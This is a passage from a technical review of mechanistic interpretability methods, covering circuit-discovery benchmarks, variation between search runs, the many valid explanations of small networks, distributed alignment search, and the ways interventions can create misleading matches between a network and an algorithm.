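In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They give no citation or data for this and don't define behavioural variance. The sentence appears in a passage on necessity and sufficiency, but the survey's formulas for those properties compare average scores rather than variance. A circuit that produced the same logit difference on every prompt could recover 100% of the model's average while explaining none of the variation between prompts.

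Published results for individual circuits don't support the survey's range either. The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the average logit difference under its original test, and the Greater-Than circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's probability difference. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model except the smallest. These figures use three different measures, and changing the ablation method can alter any of them substantially, so the survey's range is best treated as an informal impression.

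### Benchmarks and known circuits

Benchmarks are meant to make methods comparable by fixing these choices. The best known is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It has standard tasks for methods that find circuits and for methods that find where a model represents a given variable. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs, the form of EAP-IG described earlier, performs best on average among circuit-finding methods, with other gradient-based methods close behind.

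Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Seth and colleagues ran six on IOI in GPT-2 Small and also checked how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among each method's top components. (EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model.)

| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Share of the 15 heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
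| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

CD-T scores well on both faithfulness tests but finds none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which the original IOI study left largely unexplained, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove CD-T's circuit is wrong. ACDC scores poorly partly because Seth and colleagues converted its edges, which vary in number, into a fixed number of components.

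ACDC did far better than EAP-IG on the copying task. In Pythia-410M, its circuits averaged 96% accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges averaged 9%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. Across the five models, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to become even moderately faithful. A method's benchmark ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a new task or under another scoring rule.

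In models built with known circuits, researchers can check the answer directly, but the right answer still depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues traced ACDC's poor results on the two compiled Tracr models to an answer key that listed the edges needed under zero ablation. One of these edges carries only position information, so a search that uses corrupted activations need not keep it. When they used a key that matched the ablation and adapted the two older methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. These models are therefore too easy to show which method is best. The more realistic trained models in InterpBench did separate ACDC from one older method, but not from a gradient-based successor.

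### Variation between runs

A further test is to repeat the search on new prompts from the same source and compare the resulting circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traces the variation between them to three stages that sparse circuit searches share. First, an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it by exact patching. Second, they average these effects over a limited sample. Third, they apply a cut-off, which turns small differences into yes-or-no decisions. For example, with a cut-off of 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next will appear only in the first circuit. The check with exact patching covered only GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than. The paper also leaves open whether the circuits share a stable core, since its measures count every edge equally.

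A better search can reduce the variation somewhat. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP and compares it with EAP-IG in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. When the researchers resampled the prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. They also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so they searched for each template's circuit separately.

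However, the copying study shows that different circuits can be the same mechanism. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, after which the model should output the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models.

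In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same band. But a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on its own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. The researchers also took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band and added them to the core shared by all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges. The edges helped with copying in general, although comparing the diagrams would have suggested that they were specialised.

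To check that their method could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. As expected, the circuits for the two cues differed in both structure and function. The match between frequency bands was imperfect. Pythia-1.4B's circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They didn't test for specialisation at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

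Measured circuit stability depends on which parts of the circuits are compared. Seth and colleagues found Jaccard similarities of 0.80 to 0.92 between EAP-IG circuits from different random seeds, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B. They compared whole heads and MLPs, so the scores don't measure whether the circuits connect those components in the same way.

### How many explanations pass

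In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

First, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

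Second, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and tried assigning the intermediate steps to different groups of neurons. An assignment passed if swapping activations between inputs always changed the network's output as the formula predicted, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 passing assignments, with at least one for each formula.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

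The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network, two of the formulas that passed were

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big)$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ "and" and $\vee$ "or". The second is the first rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and the two can be assigned to the same pair of neurons. But some of the ambiguity is real. In the first formula, either of two neurons could play the part of $A\vee B$, so the test did not settle where the network stores that value.

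A toy network with two binary inputs also allows only limited testing, and fewer explanations might pass the tests in a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The copying study found many interchangeable circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

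Méloux and colleagues list well-known papers, including the IOI and ACDC studies, that refer to "the circuit" for a task. That phrase implies that there is only one, which the usual tests can't establish. They can support the narrower claim that a particular set of edges is enough to reproduce the behaviour on certain prompts, to a stated accuracy and under a stated ablation.

### Does it matter if several explanations are valid?

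One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If a circuit correctly predicts a model's errors, or lets someone control its behaviour, it may not matter that other valid circuits exist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. How well this reply works depends on the use, since a circuit that is enough to predict a behaviour may not be enough to remove it.

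Anyone who wants a single explanation needs stricter criteria. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in full causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out.

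Others would combine several kinds of evidence. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding the components that causally affect a behaviour does not yet explain its mechanism, and can give a false sense of understanding. It recommends studying a system at several levels, so that findings at one level constrain the explanations at another. Barez and colleagues propose checking how accurate the importance scores are, how much of the behaviour the circuit covers, whether the circuit is stable, whether it causes the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. One of their causal checks is specificity, which divides the circuit's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a circuit damaged all of these behaviours,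 the circuit would score poorly on specificity even if it passed the test for necessity.

Because repeated searches can select different edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. It filters out edges that a single search selected by chance, but it could also discard real backup routes if each run picked a different one.

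Competing explanations sometimes describe different parts of the same mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on small networks that learn group operations, the rules for combining elements such as rotations. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that the networks might be using. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that includes them.

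## Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The teams that studied group operations disagreed about algorithms. Finding a circuit can't settle that disagreement, because a circuit doesn't show what its parts compute. In causal abstraction, a researcher starts by writing down an algorithm the network might follow, then proposes where the network stores each intermediate result and tests whether changing that result affects the output as the algorithm predicts.

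The main ideas come from two papers that share several authors, and later work cites both as "Geiger et al." Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding where a network holds an intermediate result, in the paper with the two-input network, a 2023 preprint published in 2024. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed the broader mathematical theory in *Causal Abstraction*.

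### Matching an algorithm to a network

The proposed algorithm is the high-level model, made up of variables and rules for computing each one from the others. For the network that should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1, the algorithm could store the first input as $V_1$ and the second as $V_2$, then output $V_1 \wedge V_2$ ("$V_1$ and $V_2$"). The network is the low-level model, and its variables are neurons. Both are causal models because an experimenter can fix any variable in either one and recompute the variables that depend on it.

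An alignment between the two models assigns each variable $V$ of the algorithm a set of neurons $\Pi_V$ and a function $\tau_V$ that translates the neurons' values into a value of $V$. The translation is obvious for the inputs and outputs, where an input of 1 means "true" and so does an output above zero. The researcher has to find the translation for the intermediate variables by experiment.

The test uses interchange interventions, which copy a value from a run on one input (the source, $s$) into a run on another (the base, $b$). With $\mathcal H$ for the algorithm and $\mathcal L$ for the network, the matching interventions are

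$$\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal L_{\Pi_V\leftarrow\Pi_V(s)}(b)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of $V$ on the source input. The second is ordinary activation patching, and the first supplies the prediction to compare it with.

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two always agree. For every input $x$, and every intervention $I\leftarrow i$ on the network that the alignment can translate,

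$$\tau\big(\mathcal L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=\mathcal H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the input and intervention first and then running the algorithm.

Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two outputs match:

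$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb 1\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal L_{\Pi_V\leftarrow\Pi_V(s)}(b)\big)=\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}\big(\tau(b)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of base–source pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the network's accuracy. An experimenter can also swap several variables at once, taking each from its own source.

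### A variable spread over two neurons

In symbols, the two-input network computes

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,\qquad o=h_1+h_2-1.8$$

In the earlier swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1), the first neuron corresponded to $V_1$ and the network returned "false". The algorithm returns "true", so it is not a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment.

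The failure comes from the choice of coordinates, because each neuron carries some of both inputs. Two new coordinates undo the 20-degree turn:

$$y_1=h_1\cos 20^\circ+h_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad y_2=-h_1\sin 20^\circ+h_2\cos 20^\circ$$

Now $y_1$ equals the first input and $y_2$ equals the second. The experimenter copies $y_1=1$ from the source, keeps $y_2=1$ from the base, and turns the pair back into neuron values.

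| Run on (0, 1) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.2 | False |
| First neuron patched from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| First rotated coordinate patched from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

This network has four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, few enough to check by hand. Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer on all 16. Swapping the first neuron gives it on 15, an IIA of 0.94, and fails only on the pair in the table. An alignment can therefore put a variable in the wrong place and still score well. The score also needs a baseline, because a network that always answered "false" would match the algorithm on 12 of the 16 swaps.

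In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts. Paul Smolensky and other researchers described these representations in the 1980s. Methods that assign whole neurons to variables will miss them.

### How DAS learns the rotation

In the small network, the weights show which rotation to undo. In a larger one, DAS learns it by gradient descent. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations of a layer on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a rotation matrix. A distributed interchange intervention replaces $h_b$ with

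$$h'=R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(Rh_b)+\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_1}(Rh_s)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the coordinates in the named subspace. $Y_1$ contains the $k$ rotated coordinates that should hold the variable, and $Y_0$ contains the rest. The training works as follows.

1. Choose the layer, the token position if there are several, and the number of coordinates $k$.
2. Draw a base and a source, perform the swap in the algorithm, and record its answer as the target.
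3. Perform the distributed swap in the network and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Measure the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target (a penalty for giving the target a low probability), and adjust $R$ to reduce it.

Gradients flow back through the network but update only $R$, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen. $R$ must remain orthogonal, so it can rotate the activations but cannot stretch them.

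DAS uses gradient descent to avoid an exhaustive search. There are about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that checking them all would take $6\times10^8$ seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds. Because it can settle on a poor rotation, they ran it three times with different random seeds and reported the best result.

### Equality and entailment

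The first experiment used hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then asked whether it computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" as separate steps. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, E), replacing the base's left relation with the source's should change the answer from "true" to "false".

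"Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations" compares DAS with two methods that use whole neurons. One is a brute-force search over blocks of adjacent neurons, and the other converts the rotation DAS learned into the closest assignment of individual neurons. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Proposed intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neuron-aligned match |
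|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The figures are each method's best IIA across layers and settings. The perfect score came from the first layer of a 16-neuron network, with eight rotated coordinates for each relation. With one coordinate for each relation, the score was still 0.88. In the third layer, no alignment did much better than chance, possibly because the network had already merged the two relations into an answer. The first two rows are compatible because an algorithm that stores only the left relation is a coarser description of one that stores both.

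A high score for the left relation could still be misleading. If the subspace stored the identities of both objects, copying it would give later layers enough information to work out whether the objects matched. To check, the researchers kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the learned subspace, looking for a part that held the first object's identity. They found none (IIA 0.51), so the subspace apparently represents the relation itself.

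The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. BERT, an early transformer from Google, had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. A negation such as "not" reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm stores whether the first word entails the second and whether there is a negation, then combines the two. In layer 9, DAS found 256 dimensions for each variable with an IIA of 1.00, against about 0.5 for the closest neuron-aligned match. (The paper prints the same nine brute-force scores for this task as for hierarchical equality, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

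But a second rotation split the entailment subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA up to 0.98). The subspace held the two words, from which later layers could still derive the entailment relation, although it had seemed to hold the relation itself. Both networks had matched their algorithms perfectly, and only the second rotation showed that BERT had not yet computed the relation at that location.

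### What the general theory adds

The DAS paper defines constructive abstraction for variables that occupy separate sets of neurons, then extends the swaps to rotated coordinates. The theory paper justifies this extension. An ordinary intervention overwrites a whole neuron, so it can't change just one of several quantities that share the neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that edit a variable's existing rule, which they call interventionals.

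Geiger and colleagues give the example of setting one digit of a number. Changing the hundreds digit of 4,725 to 3 gives 4,325 and leaves the other digits alone. Setting the hundreds and units digits in either order gives the same result, and if the same digit is set twice, only the second change counts. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, although a single number contains them all. Geiger and colleagues prove that interventions with these two properties can be treated as ordinary interventions on a new set of variables. Interventions on rotated coordinates have both properties. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the older definition "local" and develops its own formal account of distributed abstraction.

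The theory paper also breaks every alignment into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. It illustrates them with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad z=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3)$$

For 7 and 3, the hidden values are 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Three steps turn this computation into a readable algorithm. The first drops $y_3$ and makes the output depend directly on the inputs. The second merges $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable. The third reduces that variable to whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting algorithm outputs the first number if it is, and the second otherwise.

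Another addition is a general measure of partial agreement. The researcher chooses how to compare the two models' states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the results. IIA is the special case that measures the average rate of exact output matches. An average can hide a rare but serious mismatch, so a researcher concerned about the worst case could report the largest discrepancy instead. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input but not others.

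The theory also shows how a circuit differs from an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues express a circuit claim as a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut. The claim is true if the behaviour persists when the switch is on. None of these variables represents the circuit's intermediate computations. Causal scrubbing begins with an algorithm but uses it only to choose which activations to swap, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. DAS tests what a set of directions represents and how the later computation uses it. However, a DAS result for one layer does not identify which heads and MLPs put the information there. Circuit methods can help to identify them.

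Steering also fits the framework, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If an activation has the same value on every input, swapping it between inputs never changes anything, so the network can't be using it to distinguish them. A researcher might still change the model's behaviour by pushing the activation to a value it never normally takes, but that would show how to control the model, not how it reasons.

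### Alpaca and the price range

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, DAS would in principle have to run once for every possible size of subspace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the sizes together with the rotation. Each variable $j$ gets the rotated coordinates between two adjustable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. The weight of coordinate $k$ in the swap is

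$$(M_j)_k=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

which is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. At first the edges are blurred, so gradient descent can move them. As $\beta$ shrinks during training, they sharpen, and for the final test every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if a given price fell within a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They then wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and tested the intermediate variables of each.

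| Algorithm | Variable or variables tested | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

A random rotation scores about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the gap between the hypotheses is larger than it appears from the raw scores. The two boundary algorithms scored high around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and again at the last token in later layers, as if the model worked out the comparisons early and copied them to where it needed them. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model from a state that produces an error to one that doesn't. In the successful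 runs, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the layer.

The alignments also worked on new prompts. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The two-boundary alignment scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the second case, the alignment failed only in the top layers at the final token, where the model presumably turns the result into a particular word. These results are better evidence than a high IIA on the original prompts, because a rotation that only exploited quirks of those prompts would probably not transfer.

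Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly. The highest IIA fell to 0.71, but the pattern of scores across layers and positions stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right output.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

If a model normally solves a task through a known variable, an answer that doesn't depend on that variable is suspect. Huang, Tao and colleagues used this idea to predict when a model is wrong in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They first used DAS to locate the variable on familiar prompts. For a new prompt, they copied the variable's value into several prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new prompt.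 If it did, they predicted that the answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues tried this on five kinds of task, including IOI, the price task and multiple-choice exam questions. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, or used unfamiliar inputs, such as names from another language. On familiar prompts, the method did about as well as using the model's own confidence. On the altered ones, it improved the average area under the ROC curve by 13.84% over earlier methods. This matters for safety because developers can't test every input in advance, but the method only works for tasks where someone has already identified at least part of the mechanism.

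*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied causal abstraction to reasoning about cyclic concepts, such as months. To find the month eight months after August, a model could count within the twelve-month cycle throughout, or it could add 8 and 8 as ordinary numbers and convert 16 to April. The two methods give the same answer and differ only in their intermediate steps. The paper concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

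Other studies use DAS to separate quantities within one layer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) learned one subspace for the answer's category and another for the model's preference among candidates in that category. For example, swapping the second subspace between prompts should shift the preference from "Madrid" towards "Paris".

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) divided a 22-dimensional subspace for numbers into one part that directly affects the digit the model is about to write and another that doesn't. Copying both parts from a different number made the model write that number about 80% of the time. When the two parts came from numbers with different first digits, the next digit matched the number that supplied the first part, and the second part affected what the model wrote afterwards.

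### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying only the part of an activation along a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire activation, even though the entire activation contains that direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the entire activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked whether this excess comes from the network or from how DAS is trained.

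Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, and let the columns of $P$ be the learned directions. If the score responds roughly in a straight line, then

$$\underbrace{w^\top\Delta}_{\text{whole activation}}=\underbrace{w^\top PP^\top\Delta}_{\text{learned part}}+\underbrace{w^\top(I-PP^\top)\Delta}_{\text{everything else}}$$

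Suppose copying the whole activation raises the score by 2, while copying the learned part raises it by 5. The rest of the activation must then lower it by 3. In a normal run these two effects partly cancel, but DAS has selected only the part that raises the score. Cross-entropy encourages this because the loss keeps falling as the target's probability rises, even after the output has moved as far as the network itself would move it.

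In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on one learned direction just before the output shifted the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the whole input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to reproduce the size of the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

In earlier layers, standard DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most locations, including some where copying everything had no significant effect. This is a problem when using DAS to find where a model stores something, because those locations may contribute nothing when the model runs normally. IIA partly hides the problem because it measures only whether the answer changes as predicted. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. As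 a similar precaution, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how far a learned subspace outperforms random subspaces and simpler swaps.

### What the researcher has to supply

Unlike ACDC, which needs prompts, a metric and a threshold, DAS needs a theory of how the model works. The researcher must supply an algorithm whose variables can be swapped, pairs of inputs on which the swaps change the answer, the places in the network to search and, in standard DAS, the size of each subspace. The transformation is normally a rotation, because more flexible ones can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

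The model must also be fairly good at the task, or there is no consistent behaviour to explain. Wu and colleagues only used price ranges $2.50 to $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors with narrower or wider ones. These requirements suit arithmetic and grammar better than most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Writing even one algorithm for deceiving a user, for example, is much harder than writing four for checking a price.

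According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is less conclusive, because the network may store the variable in a curved pattern that no rotation can isolate, or it may follow an algorithm that nobody tested.

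## When a match between a network and an algorithm means little

A high IIA can also be inconclusive. The search may be powerful enough to create the match it finds. A learned direction may act through a route the network does not normally use, or a swap may put the network into a state that no input produces.

### What a powerful search can match

When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they controlled for the first problem by training rotations on untrained networks with random weights, which do no better than chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because the search then had so many random directions to exploit. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That holds for the networks in their equality experiment,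 whose layers had 16 or 32 neurons, but a high score in a very wide layer means little until someone compares it with the score of an untrained network of the same width.

DAS uses only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible recoding of a layer's activations. They prove that a perfect match then always exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

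1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof gives every activation a code. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes "and", and the algorithm stores the first input as $V_1$. The map recodes the activations for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) as the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number in a pair identifies both inputs, so the first number can stand for $V_1$, with 3 and 4 meaning that $V_1$ is 1.

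Copying the first number from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives the pair (4, 2), which no input produces. The algorithm outputs "true" for this swap, so the map can decode (4, 2) as any unused activation that makes the network output "true". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map stores the algorithm's answers in this way, and the same method works for every other swap and every other algorithm.

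The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In the trained equality network, rotations had worked well in the first layer and hardly at all in the third. The non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer for the algorithms that store equality relations, so the scores no longer indicated where the network holds those relations. Even in untrained networks, the most complex maps scored above 80%.

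The researchers then tested four Pythia language models on indirect object identification (IOI), a task that only the two larger models learn. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

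The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. A likely explanation for their scores is that most swaps create a new activation, which the map can decode into one that gives the right answer.

No trained map revealed the identity of the first object in the equality network. With 1.28 million training examples, IIA stayed below about 0.55 even on those examples. With 1,000, it exceeded 0.99 on the training set, which suggests that the map lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set.

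### Restricting and testing the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations scored close to perfect only after training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some store it in other ways. A rotation may miss such information, but an unrestricted map can match the network to almost any algorithm. They call this a dilemma in their title and know of no principled way to resolve it.

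Whether testing on unfamiliar inputs helps depends on what is unfamiliar about them. In the main IOI experiments, the training and test sentences differed but shared many names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. In the equality task, the test objects were freshly drawn random vectors, yet maps for untrained networks still did well. New examples of the same kind may therefore not be enough to expose a spurious match.

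Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. The untrained 410-million-parameter model needed a deep map, while one- and two-layer maps were enough late in training. That difference is informative, but it doesn't establish how much complexity is too much. Researchers who use probes have faced the same problem, since a complex probe can memorise its task, and they never agreed on a solution.

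### A route the network does not normally use

Some risk remains even when the search is limited to a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching one direction can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on the source prompt and −1 on the base prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although later layers would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Copying either number, or both, leaves the output unchanged. But suppose we copy only the part along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

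$$h'=h_b+(v^\top h_s-v^\top h_b)\,v=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\,v=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but the output changes because of the dormant one. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the variable.

MLPs offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream. The output weights therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity (their null space) to zero.

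Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on IOI, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Both lie between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original IOI study had found no significant role for the MLP. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name, and a higher figure means it reversed the preference.

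| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

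Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, though patching the entire MLP did not reduce it at all. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part, which has no effect by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, so Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and they regard that direction as a faithful account of how the model represents the order of the names.

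### The dispute over the illusion

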